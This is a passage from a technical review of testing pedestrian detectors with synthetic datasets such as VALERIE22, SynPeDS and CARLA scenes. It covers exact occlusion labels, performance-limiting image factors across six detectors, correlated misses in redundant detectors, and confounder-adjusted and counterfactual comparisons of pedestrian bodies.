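| `contrast_rgb_full` | 36.8 | contrast with the background |
| `contrast_edge` | 36.8 | contrast with the background along the outline |
| `contrast_rgb` | 17.8 | a further measure of contrast |
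| `perceived_lightness` | 43.7 | how light the person appears |

A separate file describes the whole scene. In the printed example, the sun is where it would be in Munich at 10:30 on 25 April 2020, and the weather is clear.

### Why a renderer can measure occlusion exactly

An annotator who sees a head above a parked car has to guess where the feet are. A renderer can draw the same person without the car. The software first draws the pedestrian alone and counts the pixels, $N_{\text{alone}}$. It then draws the complete scene and counts the pixels $N_{\text{visible}}$ in which this pedestrian is still the nearest object:

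$$\text{occlusion} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{visible}}}{N_{\text{alone}}} = 1 - \frac{6}{315} = 0.981$$

For the second count, the software produces an extra image in which every object has its own colour. The colour encodes the object's number as $65{,}536R + 256G + B$, where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the red, green and blue values. Object 342, which hides the pedestrian in the table, therefore has red 0, green 1 and blue 86. VALERIE22 includes these images and the complete outline of each person, so users can recalculate the occlusion themselves.

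The method also avoids the false occlusion that the benchmarks' boxes can produce. Under the CityPersons rule, a pedestrian 46 pixels tall gets a full box 19 pixels wide, but the person in the table is only 13 pixels wide. Even if nothing blocked this person, the rule would give an occlusion of about 31%, while the pixel count would give zero.

Even so, the values are exact only for a simplified image. A pixel at the edge of a body may mix the colours of the coat and the wall behind it, and blur spreads them further. Stauner and colleagues turn these effects off when they calculate the labels, so that each pixel belongs to a single object. This hardly matters for a nearby pedestrian with thousands of pixels, but it matters more for one with six visible pixels, because most or all of them lie at an edge.

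It is less clear what the software should measure for other properties, such as contrast. The record above has three contrast values, two of which are each twice the third. Hagn distinguishes between comparing the whole silhouette with its background, comparing each segment, and comparing only the edges. A renderer can calculate all of these precisely, but only tests with a detector can show which one best predicts a miss.

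### Sequences designed for testing

In photographs of real traffic, attributes tend to occur together. For example, someone kneeling may also be partly hidden behind the car they are repairing. Rendering lets a tester change one attribute and keep the rest the same, and SynPeDS has two groups of images made this way.

One dataset is for testing pose and has about 4,000 training images and two test sets with about 5,300 images. The designers chose a few values for each of the following: the 3D person or clothing, the pose, the rotation towards the camera, the person's position, the sun and the camera position. They then rendered every combination, so each pose appears with the same people, in the same places and under the same light as every other pose.

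The other group resembles the Euro NCAP tests of emergency braking for pedestrians. It includes a pedestrian who steps out between two parked cars, one who crosses a four-lane road from behind a car, and others who cross while a car turns left or right. For the scenario with two parked cars, the designers varied 13 dimensions:

- where the test car stands
- which 3D person appears, where, in what pose and facing which way
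- the types and colours of both parked cars, and where the second one stands
- the lighting, the sun's direction and its height above the horizon

Rendering every combination of values on all 13 dimensions is impossible, since even five values on each would give $5^{13}$, or about 1.2 billion, images. The designers instead used a three-way test plan, in which every combination of values on any three dimensions occurs in at least one image. A given 3D person thus appears in every pose at every position, but not necessarily with every colour of parked car. The plan required just over 16,000 images.

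Such a plan can reveal a weakness that depends on two or three properties together, but it may miss one that depends on four. It also guarantees only that a combination occurs, not how often, so a tester comparing two poses still has to check that they appear under similar conditions. The project ran extensive tests on these images, mainly with an older detector called SSD, and found that contrast and the visible part of the body affected detection.

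Because the designers chose the combinations, the average miss rate on these images cannot be used to estimate the miss rate in traffic. Comparing slices is still useful, but a tester needs separate data on how often a weakness's conditions occur on the road to estimate how often it would matter there.

### What exact metadata don't guarantee

The number of 3D people in the project's data grew from 13 to 89, but only 52 of them differ in more than their clothes. Even if each of the 200,000 images showed only one person, each of the 89 would appear more than 2,000 times on average. Grau and Hagn explain that detailed 3D models are expensive to make, so it makes sense to reuse them as much as possible.

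This reuse makes slices less reliable than their size suggests. Suppose a slice contains five 3D people who appear equally often. A detector misses four of them at its average rate of 6%, and the fifth at 60%. The slice's miss rate is then 16.8%, almost three times the average, and it would be about the same with 500 images or 50,000. The slice would count as a systematic weakness, although the problem may be a single unusual 3D model. A tester can check for this by using the models' identity numbers to calculate a miss rate for each 3D person.

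Hagn's own experiment shows that individual 3D models can matter in this way. He tested two detectors on part of the VALERIE data, one trained on CityPersons and the other on EuroCity Persons. He first used a separate classifier to exclude pedestrians who were hard to detect because of their size, occlusion or contrast. Among the remaining people, the first detector missed 23 of the 3D models at least some of the time and the second missed 15. Several of the models that both detectors missed were kneeling or sitting, and one wore traditional Arab clothing. But two were standing European women, and none of the recorded attributes explained why the detectors missed them. Hagn noticed that both were making unusual gestures, which his list of attributes did not include.

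A lack of variety also affects training. Stauner and colleagues trained a segmentation network on a growing number of tranches and tested it on Cityscapes photographs. Its IoU for people was 40.8% with the first two tranches, which contain 13 people, and 73.3% with all the tranches, which contain 89. A network trained on Cityscapes itself reached 78.5%. The later tranches also brought more images and better rendering, so the additional people don't explain the whole improvement. But more images alone don't seem to be enough. Grau and Hagn got better results on Cityscapes with VALERIE22, which has far fewer images, than with SynPeDS. They attribute this to VALERIE22's greater variety of people.

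Designers can also introduce a bias by accident. According to Grau and Hagn, adding tranche 4 to the training data made the network worse on Cityscapes because the tranche placed pedestrians in an unrealistic pattern. They could identify the cause because the metadata contain the exact position of every person. The VALERIE sequence that Hagn used for his tests has a fixed camera angle and flat streets, so almost all pedestrians appear at a similar height in the image. As a result, he couldn't determine whether vertical position affects detection. Night scenes have a similar problem in SynPeDS because only a few sequences in the last two tranches contain them.

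The published metadata also lack some of the attributes that a tester may want most. The VALERIE22 record has no entry for age, sex, skin colour or clothing. It identifies the 3D model only by number, and the database describing the models is not part of the release. Such attributes are easy to include. For example, each record in *CARLA-BSP* (2023), a pedestrian dataset made with the CARLA simulator, gives the person's age group and sex. Users of VALERIE22 can partly fill the gap by describing each 3D model once and applying the description to every image of it, which is much less work than describing every pedestrian separately.

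### Other synthetic pedestrians

Some synthetic datasets have far more people than SynPeDS, and others far fewer. *MOTSynth* (2021) turns 579 pedestrian models from the video game Grand Theft Auto V into more than 9,519 different pedestrians by randomly changing their clothes, bags, hair and beards. AI Sweden's *SMIRK Dataset* has eight pedestrians. It is meant for a very narrow ODD, a straight country road in clear weather with no other traffic, so fewer conditions need testing. It also includes five plain grey shapes that cross the road like pedestrians, which let testers check for false alarms.

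More recent datasets mostly add other sensors or information about behaviour. *Synthetic Data Generation Framework, Dataset, and Efficient Deep Model* (2024) introduced PedSynth, a set of 947 video clips from CARLA (about 398,000 frames) labelled by whether a pedestrian crosses the road. *ARCANE-PedSynth* (2026) provides software for producing such clips with several pedestrians at once. *DVS-PedX* (2025) combines scenes from CARLA with real videos and converts both into the output of an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness instead of complete pictures. These datasets help researchers predict what a pedestrian will do, which is a different task from testing whether a detector misses people in certain clothes or poses.

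The labels in AITHENA's *Synthetic data set generated using Simcenter Prescan* (2025) are closer to those in the KI Absicherung data. Siemens produced the data set with its own simulation software and included camera images, laser and radar data, exact distances and a unique number for every object. However, it covers only one simple scenario, a pedestrian crossing in front of a vehicle.

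## Six detectors compared on twenty-one image factors

Volkswagen used the KI-A images to find out whether different detectors have the same weaknesses. Bayzidi, Smajić and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, trained six detectors and examined how 21 properties of the image or the pedestrian affected each of them. Alen Smajić's master's thesis at Goethe University Frankfurt, *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors* (2022), gives the results for each detector in more detail.

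Bayzidi and colleagues looked for performance limiting factors, which are properties that lower detection no matter how common they were in the training data. This excludes properties that cause misses only because the detector saw too few examples, a problem that more training images could fix. The team concludes that performance limiting factors affect detectors of different designs similarly.

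### The detectors and their training

Three of the detectors are two-stage designs, which first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify each region. Faster R-CNN is the basic version. Mask R-CNN also outlines each person, and Keypoint R-CNN also locates joints such as shoulders and knees. The other three, SSD300, RetinaNet and FCOS, find and classify objects in a single pass. SSD300 shrinks every image to 300 by 300 pixels and processes 97 images a second, compared with 4 to 16 for the rest. FCOS is the only one that doesn't start from a set of template boxes.

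All six detectors use the same backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. The backbone is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The team trained every detector on 56,161 KI-A images and tested it on another 145,518. According to Smajić, about 70% of the pedestrians in the test images came from 3D models that also appeared in the training images. The detectors performed only slightly worse on the other 30%.

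For the test on photographs, the team fine-tuned five of the detectors on 2,700 CityPersons images and tested them on 500. They left out Keypoint R-CNN because CityPersons has no joint annotations. The team treated pedestrians, cyclists, people sitting and people in unusual postures as one class, so the results can't be compared with scores on the benchmark's reasonable subset.

### A safety-oriented metric

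Smajić's metric counts misses only among people he considers relevant to safety, which excludes everyone more than 50 m away. He based this limit on a driving speed of 50 km/h. At that speed, the stopping distance is 40 m in normal braking and 27.5 m in emergency braking, according to the German testing organisation TÜV Rheinland.

The metric also leaves out "heavily crowded" people, whose box overlaps that of someone nearer the car by at least 60% of either box's area. Smajić argues that detecting the person in front is often enough, and that people farther behind will come into view as the car moves. But a child walking just behind an adult could also fall into this group, and missing the child would not affect the detector's recall.

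A prediction counts as a match at an IoU of 0.25 instead of the usual 0.5. A box drawn only around the visible 40% of a partly hidden pedestrian, for example, is a miss on the benchmarks but a match here. Each detector has one confidence threshold, chosen on separate validation images to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predictions that are correct) and recall:

$$F_1 = 2\cdot\frac{\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

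The table gives recall under this metric and the log-average miss rate that the benchmarks use.

| Detector | Recall, KI-A | Recall, CityPersons | Log-average miss rate, KI-A | Log-average miss rate, CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD300 | 68.1% | 55.8% | 85.6% | 83.5% |
| RetinaNet | 85.4% | 75.4% | 39.9% | 42.6% |
| FCOS | 87.4% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 38.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 88.8% | 80.2% | 50.9% | 61.0% |
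| Mask R-CNN | 89.4% | 80.5% | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| Keypoint R-CNN | 88.8% | not tested | 51.4% | not tested |

(These are the thesis figures. The conference paper swaps the KI-A scores of Mask and Keypoint R-CNN, which hardly differ.)

Which detector performs best depends on the metric. Mask R-CNN has the highest recall on both datasets, but FCOS has by far the lowest log-average miss rate. Smajić attributes the difference to confidence thresholds, since he measures recall only at each detector's best threshold, while the log-average miss rate covers many.

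Every detector did worse on CityPersons. Mask R-CNN's miss rate, for example, rose from 10.6% to 19.5%. The detectors had only about a twentieth as many CityPersons images to learn from, so the higher miss rates don't show that photographs are harder in themselves.

### How the factors are calculated

The team took 17 of the factors from earlier research and added four: boundary edge strength, background edge strength, contrast to background and crowdedness. Some factors come from pixel brightness and others from the size and position of the boxes. Six, including fog and wetness, come from the metadata that the KI-A renderer saved with each image.

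Boundary edge strength measures how clearly a pedestrian's outline stands out. A standard filter calculates how much the brightness changes at each pixel $i$ in the horizontal direction, $d_x(i)$, and in the vertical direction, $d_y(i)$. The software combines the two and averages the result over a thin band $B$ along the outline:

$$M_i = \sqrt{d_x(i)^2 + d_y(i)^2}, \qquad s_B = \frac{1}{255\,|B|}\sum_{i \in B} M_i$$

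To find the band, the software slightly enlarges one copy of the pedestrian's silhouette, slightly shrinks another, and subtracts the smaller from the larger. A pedestrian in a black jacket in front of a dark building has a low value.

Entropy measures the variety of grey levels inside the pedestrian's box. If $P_k$ is the share of pixels with grey level $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_{k=0}^{255} P_k \log_2 P_k$$

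A box of a single grey level has an entropy of 0, and one with all 256 levels in equal amounts has an entropy of 8. Entropy doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged. The box also includes some background, so its entropy can be high even when the person is wearing a plain coat, if there is a busy shop window behind them.

The occlusion ratio is the hidden share of the body, which the KI-A renderer calculates from pixel counts.

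Crowdedness measures how much a pedestrian's box $b_i$ overlaps with the boxes of other people in the image. With $A$ for area, it is

$$C_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{A(b_i \cap b_j)}{A(b_i)} \cdot \frac{\min(A(b_i), A(b_j))}{\max(A(b_i), A(b_j))}$$

The second fraction reduces the effect of overlap between people at very different distances, whose boxes differ in size. If two people each have a box of 40 by 100 pixels, and one box is 20 pixels to the right of the other, half of each box is overlapped and each person has a crowdedness of 0.5. If a distant person's box of 16 by 40 pixels lies entirely inside one of these larger boxes, the overlap adds 0.16 to the distant person's crowdedness and 0.03 to the nearer person's.

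### Sixteen factors or nine

The researchers plotted performance against the value of each factor, using recall for properties of a pedestrian and the F1 score for properties of a whole image. Each graph also showed how common each value was in the training data. They counted a factor as limiting if performance dropped and a lack of training examples didn't explain the drop. They judged this by eye, partly because a correlation coefficient can be low when the relationship isn't a straight line.

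Smajić accepted 16 factors and rejected five. The conference paper, which came out a month earlier and uses the same experiments, accepted only nine. The table gives Smajić's rating of each factor's effect and the paper's verdict. A dash means the dataset had no values for the factor.

| Factor | What it measures | Effect, KI-A | Effect, CityPersons | Accepted in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
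| Entropy | variety of grey levels in the box | high | high | no |
| Occlusion ratio | hidden share of the body | high | high | yes |
| Boundary edge strength | clarity of the outline | high | high | yes |
| Box aspect ratio | width of the box relative to height | high | high | no |
| Box height | height in pixels | medium | high | yes |
| Fog intensity | fog added by the renderer | high | – | yes |
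| Visible pixels | number of body pixels in view | none | high | no |
| Background edge strength | edges behind the person | medium | medium | yes |
| Distance | metres from the camera | medium | medium | yes |
| Truncation | whether the image border cuts the person off | medium | – | no |
| Crowdedness | overlap with other people's boxes | medium | none | yes |
| Edge strength | edges in the whole image | low | low | yes |
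| Foreground brightness | brightness of the person | low | none | no |
| Sky type | amount of cloud | low | – | no |
| Time of day | height of the sun | low | – | no |
| Wetness | dry, moist or wet ground | low | – | yes |
| Lens flare | stray light in the lens | none | – | no |
| Vignetting | darkening towards the image border | none | – | no |
| Contrast | spread of grey levels | none | none | no |
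| Contrast to background | difference in contrast between person and background | none | none | no |
| Brightness | brightness of the whole image | none | none | no |

Smajić names entropy, occlusion, boundary edge strength and aspect ratio as the four most severe factors. The paper puts occlusion first and does not accept entropy or aspect ratio. The two verdicts differ on seven of the 21 factors, so judging the graphs by eye is unreliable for borderline cases.

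Boundary edge strength has strong support. At the lowest values, recall fell by 50% on both datasets, although the training data contained many such pedestrians. Aspect ratio has much weaker support because most boxes in the training data have nearly the same proportions. Smajić calls the shortage of other shapes the main problem, which by his own definition is a reason to reject the factor. He also accepted sky type because detection was worst under a clear sky, though he suspected that something else in those images was responsible.

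A rejected factor may still harm detection. Smajić rejected lens flare because too few training images contained it, and Bayzidi and colleagues recommend adding more examples of the rejected factors and testing again. "Contrast to background" compares how much the grey levels vary within the pedestrian with how much they vary within the background. An evenly black coat in front of an evenly white wall therefore has a value of zero, the same as it would in front of an evenly black wall. Rejecting this factor doesn't conflict with the other KI Absicherung tests in which contrast affected detection. Boundary edge strength is closer to the usual meaning of standing out from the background.

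### Where the detectors agree and differ

The detectors responded most alike to fog. All six got steadily worse as it thickened, and the densest fog reduced performance by more than 50%. Performance also fell by about 10% when the sun was low, and by almost as much on wet roads. Mask and Keypoint R-CNN performed much like Faster R-CNN in most graphs, so learning to outline people or locate their joints didn't make a detector noticeably more robust.

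Smajić found two clear differences between the detectors. When the image border cut a pedestrian off, recall fell by about 10% for the three two-stage detectors and about 20% for the one-stage detectors. On CityPersons, FCOS was far better than the others at detecting pedestrians with few visible pixels.

Some of the larger differences were between datasets. Recall fell by over 30% for very bright pedestrians on KI-A but did not visibly change on CityPersons. People very close to the camera were the easiest to detect on CityPersons, but on KI-A they were harder to detect than people a little farther away. Smajić warns that the CityPersons curves are less reliable because they come from only 500 images.

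### How strong the evidence for shared weaknesses is

The six detectors are not independent tests, because they all use the same backbone, started from the same ImageNet weights and were trained on the same KI-A images. Three of them are also variants of one design. Any of these similarities could explain why the detectors' curves look alike. A stronger test would include detectors with different backbones and training data.

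The results on CityPersons aren't fully independent of those on KI-A. The team started the CityPersons training from the KI-A detectors, so a weakness that appears on both datasets may have carried over from the KI-A training.

Occlusion has a further problem, because CityPersons doesn't record how many pixels of a body are hidden. Smajić estimated the hidden share with a linear regression that he fitted to synthetic KI-A pedestrians:

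$$\hat{o} = 0.114 + 3.51\cdot 10^{-6}A - 9.08\cdot 10^{-6}V + 0.719R + 0.199C$$

Here $A$ is the area of the full-body box in pixels, and $V$ is the number of visible body pixels. $R$ and $C$ are the shares of the box's rows and columns that contain no visible part of the person. On KI-A, the estimates were wrong by 9.6 percentage points on average. Smajić had no true values to check the CityPersons estimates against.

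The fixed proportions of the CityPersons boxes add to the error. The regression estimates 19% occlusion for a fully visible pedestrian who is 200 pixels tall and 50 wide and covers 6,000 pixels, partly because the box is 82 pixels wide and has empty columns. The estimate starts from 11% even with no empty rows or columns, and the most common value in the CityPersons training data is also about 11%.

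These errors may explain why the occlusion curves look different on the two datasets. On KI-A, recall held up well until about 40% of the body was hidden and collapsed beyond 90%. On CityPersons, it fell steadily from the start. Errors in the estimate would smooth out a sharp drop, because some people estimated to be 30% hidden would really be 50% hidden.

Similar curves also don't show that two detectors miss the same people. Each could find 60% of half-hidden pedestrians but miss different ones. Neither publication reports how often two detectors missed the same person, though this could be calculated from Smajić's data, which include every detector's result for each pedestrian.

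### Evidence from newer detectors

More recent work also found shared weaknesses across a wider range of designs. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons. Three were versions of YOLOv12, which relies heavily on attention, the mechanism behind transformer networks. Across the detectors, miss rates were higher for people seen from the side, with parallel legs or with straight arms, and hidden legs caused more misses than a hidden head. The higher miss rate for side views is especially important for safety because people crossing the road usually appear from the side.

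At a confidence threshold of 0.25, a hidden left knee raised the miss rate by about 28 percentage points for ALFNet but only about 7 for Cascade R-CNN. Cascade R-CNN's overall miss rate was also much lower, at 5.6% compared with 34.1%. If 39% of left knees were hidden, the average for all joints, a hidden knee roughly doubled ALFNet's miss rate and tripled Cascade R-CNN's. Cascade R-CNN had also trained on more varied data, so its design may not be the reason for its better results.

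Evidence on foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data, is mostly indirect. *GroundingPI* (2026) presents such a model for locating objects in general. It still has trouble placing precise boxes around tiny objects, although IoU scoring accounts for part of the effect of small size. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested Grounding DINO, which searches for whatever a text prompt describes. The model missed some of the artificial objects inserted into street photographs.

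A foundation model's features may still contain information about what an ordinary detector misses. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compared a detector's internal features with those of a foundation model and rejected images where the two were inconsistent. On COCO, a general collection of photographs, the detector found 64.3% of people before this filter and 84.5% of those in the accepted images, at a false positive rate of 5%. The filter only rejects images, so the result doesn't show how many of the missed people a second detector would find.

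### Why shared weaknesses matter for redundancy

A car can run two detectors and react if either finds a pedestrian, so it overlooks only the people both miss. If each detector misses 10% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss $0.10 \times 0.10$, or 1%.

Now suppose both detectors have the same weakness. In a quarter of cases, say when the pedestrian's outline is faint, each misses 28%, and in the rest each misses 4%. Both still have an average miss rate of 10%:

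$$0.25 \times 0.28 + 0.75 \times 0.04 = 0.10$$

Even if their misses are independent within each group, the joint miss rate is

$$0.25 \times 0.28^2 + 0.75 \times 0.04^2 = 0.0208$$

or about 2.1%, twice what the averages suggest. About 94% of these joint misses are pedestrians with faint outlines. For them the joint miss rate is 7.8%, compared with 0.16% for everyone else. If the second detector instead had its 28% miss rate in a different quarter of cases, the joint miss rate would be only 0.64%. Differences like the one Smajić found for pedestrians at the image border could therefore make some pairs of detectors more useful than others.

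In general, two detectors with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their misses have a joint miss rate of

$$p_{\text{both}} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The faint-outline example corresponds to a correlation of only 0.12. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports correlations close to 0.60 between the errors of image classifiers, even for the most diverse networks compared. The tasks were simple, such as recognising handwritten characters, so the figure may not hold for pedestrian detection. If it did, two detectors that each miss 10% of pedestrians would both miss the same 6.4%, and adding the second would prevent only about a third of the first detector's misses.

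Correlated misses also undermine a common way to reduce testing. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show with 95% confidence that a system misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000. Testing the whole system takes about 30,000 independent cases without a single miss. If the system uses two independent detectors, the manufacturer only has to show that each misses at most one in 100. This takes about 370 cases without a miss for each detector, or 740 in total, according to the formula that Gottschalk and colleagues give. But if each detector misses one in 100 and the correlation between their misses is 0.12, the joint miss rate is about 0.13%, or 13 times the target, and testing each detector separately would not reveal this.

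Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to make the errors less correlated. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of the same three-dimensional digit, as a simple stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but the errors were still not independent. For real vehicles, *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes recording each object on which a camera detector and a laser-based one disagree, and using the object's attributes to explain the disagreement. The same records could show which kinds of pedestrian both sensors miss, as long as the test data include pedestrians that neither detected.

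## Separating one attribute from another in the CARLA simulator

A slice can have a high miss rate because of something other than the attribute that defines it. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians near the car and 25% of those far away, whatever their age. In the test set, 70% of the children are far away, but only 30% of the adults. The miss rates are then

$$\text{children: } 0.3 \times 5\% + 0.7 \times 25\% = 19\%$$

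$$\text{adults: } 0.7 \times 5\% + 0.3 \times 25\% = 11\%$$

Age has no effect on this detector, although the detector appears systematically worse at detecting children. The gap disappears if the tester compares children with adults at similar distances.

Distance is a confounder in this example because it varies with age in the test set and also affects detection. A confounder can even reverse a difference. If the detector missed 4% of near children and 22% of far ones, it would be better at detecting children than adults at both distances. Yet the overall miss rate for children would be 16.6%, still above the 11% for adults.

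To remove the effect of distance, the tester calculates the gap within each distance band $d$ and averages the results, with the same weights $w_d$ for both groups:

$$\text{adjusted gap} = \sum_d w_d\,(m_{\text{child},d} - m_{\text{adult},d})$$

Here $m$ is the miss rate. With equal weights for near and far, the adjusted gap is zero in the first example and minus 2 percentage points in the second.

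### When adjusting gives the wrong answer

Adjusting for pixel height needs more care than adjusting for distance, because a child appears shorter in the image than an adult at the same distance. Pixel height is therefore a mediator, a property that the attribute changes and that in turn affects detection. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the attribute's own effect.

Now suppose a detector misses 5% of people who are at least 100 pixels tall and 25% of smaller ones, again regardless of age. In the Cityscapes camera, a 1.7 m adult is less than 100 pixels tall beyond about 38 m, and a 1.0 m child beyond about 23 m. At 30 m, the detector misses 25% of these children and 5% of the adults. If the tester instead compares people of equal pixel height, the child at 30 m is matched with an adult at 51 m, and the detector misses 25% of both groups.

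Both comparisons are correct. Comparing at equal distance shows the risk to a child who steps into the road 30 m ahead, which is five times an adult's. Comparing at equal pixel height shows whether anything about children besides their size, such as their proportions or clothes, causes misses. In this example nothing does, so a higher-resolution camera would probably help more than extra training images of children. But a manufacturer who reported only the second comparison would hide the higher risk to children at the same distance.

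Clothing raises the same problem. A dark coat is hard to see at night largely because it doesn't stand out from the background, so adjusting for contrast would make the coat seem to have little effect on detection.

### Identifying each pedestrian in CARLA

With recorded traffic, a tester can only adjust for properties that somebody has measured. A simulator lets the tester hold properties constant instead. In *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving*, Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila (2021) did this with the CARLA simulator for the KI Absicherung project.

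The version of CARLA the team used recorded which pixels showed pedestrians, but not which pedestrian each pixel belonged to, so a tester couldn't look up the age or shirt colour of a particular person in an image. The team changed the simulator's source code to add a sensor adapted from CARLA's simulated radar. It sends out rays from the car at 200,000 points per scene, with a range of 200 m, and each ray stops at the first object it hits. If that object is a pedestrian, the sensor records the number that CARLA gave the person when it placed them in the town. The number identifies the person's 3D body, and with it their age, gender, skin colour and the colours of their shirt and trousers. The software also saves the person's position, the sun's angle and the density of fog.

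A pedestrian with only a few visible pixels can fall between the rays and get no metadata, so some heavily occluded pedestrians are missing from the results. The team accepted this because more rays would have taken too much computation.

The team generated 10,099 images in a small virtual town with narrow streets, 150 pedestrians and 30 vehicles. They used 7,394 images for training, 1,303 for validation and 1,402 for testing, all with CARLA's default daytime weather. They tested DeepLabv3+, a semantic segmentation network, so the scores are IoU values for individual pedestrians rather than miss rates. They trained it from scratch five times, each with a different random seed to set the network's starting values. A low score that appears in all five versions is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

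The training and test images came from the same simulator, so there was no domain gap, a difference between two kinds of image (such as rendered and photographed) that changes how a model performs. The experiments show what this network learned from CARLA, so they provide little evidence about the miss rate on a real street.

### Changing only the position

For the first controlled test, the team placed one 3D body alone in the scene and varied its distance from the car from 10 to 35 m and its sideways position from 6 m on the left to 7 m on the right. They sampled each position five times with different orientations, for a total of 2,046 images.

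The IoU was generally higher close to the car, as expected, but the two sides differed. On the right, it dropped once the pedestrian was 6 m or more from the centre. The pedestrian stood on grass at those positions, while people in the training images had mostly been on pavements and crossings. The team suggests this may explain the drop.

The test can't confirm this explanation. Only one setting changed in the simulator, but moving a person also changes what is behind them, where they appear in the image and how large they are. The green background could have lowered the IoU even if the training images had included people on grass. Placing the body on a patch of grass near the centre, and on pavement 6 m to the right, would help separate the effects of ground and position. The Lamarr Institute concludes more cautiously from the same result that something besides distance affects performance.

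### Changing only the body

In the next test, the team kept the pedestrian 12 m straight ahead and swapped the body. CARLA had 26 bodies (20 adults and six children). Showing them in different orientations gave 181 images, about seven per body.

The IoU differed between bodies, even though the place and the light were the same. It also varied much more with orientation for some bodies than for others. The team checked whether the network did better on bodies that it had seen more often in training. The number of training examples can't be the only cause of the differences. Body 26 was common in the training images and had a high IoU, as that explanation predicts, but the network did about as well on body 8, which was much rarer, and worse on body 12, a child, which was as common as body 26. Adding training images of a body on which the network does poorly therefore won't necessarily help.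 The team didn't retrain the network with a different mix of bodies to test this.

The child bodies are about half as tall as the adult ones, so they cover far fewer pixels at the same distance. Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila suspect that physical size accounts for most of the apparent effect of age, and they warn against mistaking correlation for causation. But size is a mediator here, meaning that age affects detection through size. Even if size explains the whole difference, the network still does worse on a child 12 m away than on an adult in the same place.

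Some of that difference may come from the scoring, since the same error in pixels lowers the IoU more for a smaller figure. For example, if the network missed a strip 2 pixels wide around the edge of each figure, the IoU would be 0.87 for an adult of 136 by 40 pixels and 0.75 for a child half as tall and half as wide.

Swapping the body also changes several attributes at once. For example, most of the white-skinned bodies had a lower IoU than the brown and tanned ones, but each body also has its own clothes and build. With only 26 bodies, the test can't separate the effect of skin colour from that of the other attributes. A better test would keep one body and change only its skin colour.

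### Day against night

The team then repeated the 181 images at night. All 26 bodies had a lower IoU than by day, but some lost much more than others. Body 15, which had done well in daylight, lost more than bodies 4 and 26. The IoU for the child bodies was consistently below 5%, which means the network hardly marked them. The pedestrians stood under a street lamp, so the results might have been slightly worse elsewhere.

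This uneven loss is an interaction, in which the effect of one attribute depends on another. A tester can't predict from daytime results which bodies will do worst at night, and so has to test the combination directly. However, the network's training included no night images, so the experiment doesn't show whether darkness itself limits performance.

A later CARLA study controlled less of the scene but included more weather conditions. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) ran the simulator with selected types of pedestrian and one weather setting at a time, collecting roughly 1,000 images per run. They argue that small real-world datasets can't separate confounders, because nobody can record the same people in the same street in both clear weather and fog. Unlike the 2021 network, their detector was trained on photographs, so the rendered test images also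 looked different from its training data. They report that body size and skin tone affected detection, depending on how pedestrians with these attributes were distributed in the scene. The car drove on autopilot and took a picture every five seconds, so two runs could still differ in where the pedestrians stood.

### Matching pedestrians instead of rendering them again

A direct way to test a body's effect on existing images would be to render each scene again with a different body in the same place, but with 24,424 pedestrians and 25 alternative bodies, that would take more than 600,000 renderings. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, propose a method that avoids these renderings by using pedestrians already in the data. A counterfactual is the answer to a "what if" question, in this case what the IoU would have been if another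 body had stood there. The method estimates this IoU from the most similar pedestrian who has the other body.

They applied the method to the 7,394 training images from the 2021 experiments. To compare two bodies, it works as follows:

1. Calculate each body's average IoU and take the difference. This is the ordinary gap.
2. Take each pedestrian with the less common body and describe them by five properties: distance, visible share of the body, number of pixels, area of the box, and position of the box's left edge. Every property is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
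3. Find the pedestrian with the other body whose five values are closest.
4. Discard the pair if the two are more than 0.2 apart.
5. Subtract one IoU from the other in each remaining pair, and average the results. This is the matched gap.

The distance between two pedestrians $x$ and $y$ in steps 3 and 4 is the ordinary straight-line distance:

$$\text{dist}(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{5}(x_k - y_k)^2}$$

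If the rescaled values differ by 0.05, 0.10, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.12, for example, the distance is 0.17 and the pair counts.

A matched gap about as large as the ordinary one suggests that the body itself is the cause. If the matched gap is close to zero, the cause is more likely one of the five properties, or something that varies with them.

This only works if pedestrians with similar property values also tend to have a similar IoU. To check, the researchers paired pedestrians from the whole dataset and measured how much the IoU differed within pairs. With random pairs, the differences had a standard deviation of about 0.35. Matching on a single property reduced it by up to 13%, and adding more properties reduced it further, with diminishing returns. The five properties are therefore informative about IoU, but pedestrians who match on all of them can still have quite different IoUs.

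### Which bodies were really weak

Bodies 9 and 23 had the lowest average IoU. The table compares each of them with the four best bodies. A positive number means the better body scored higher.

| Better body | Ordinary gap to body 9 | Matched gap to body 9 | Ordinary gap to body 23 | Matched gap to body 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
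| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Bodies 9 and 23 look equally weak before matching. After matching, body 9 is almost level with the best bodies, while body 23 falls slightly further behind. The researchers conclude that body 9 is not itself a weakness, so generating more training images of it would not help. More images could help with body 23, which appeared only about half as often as body 26 in the training data.

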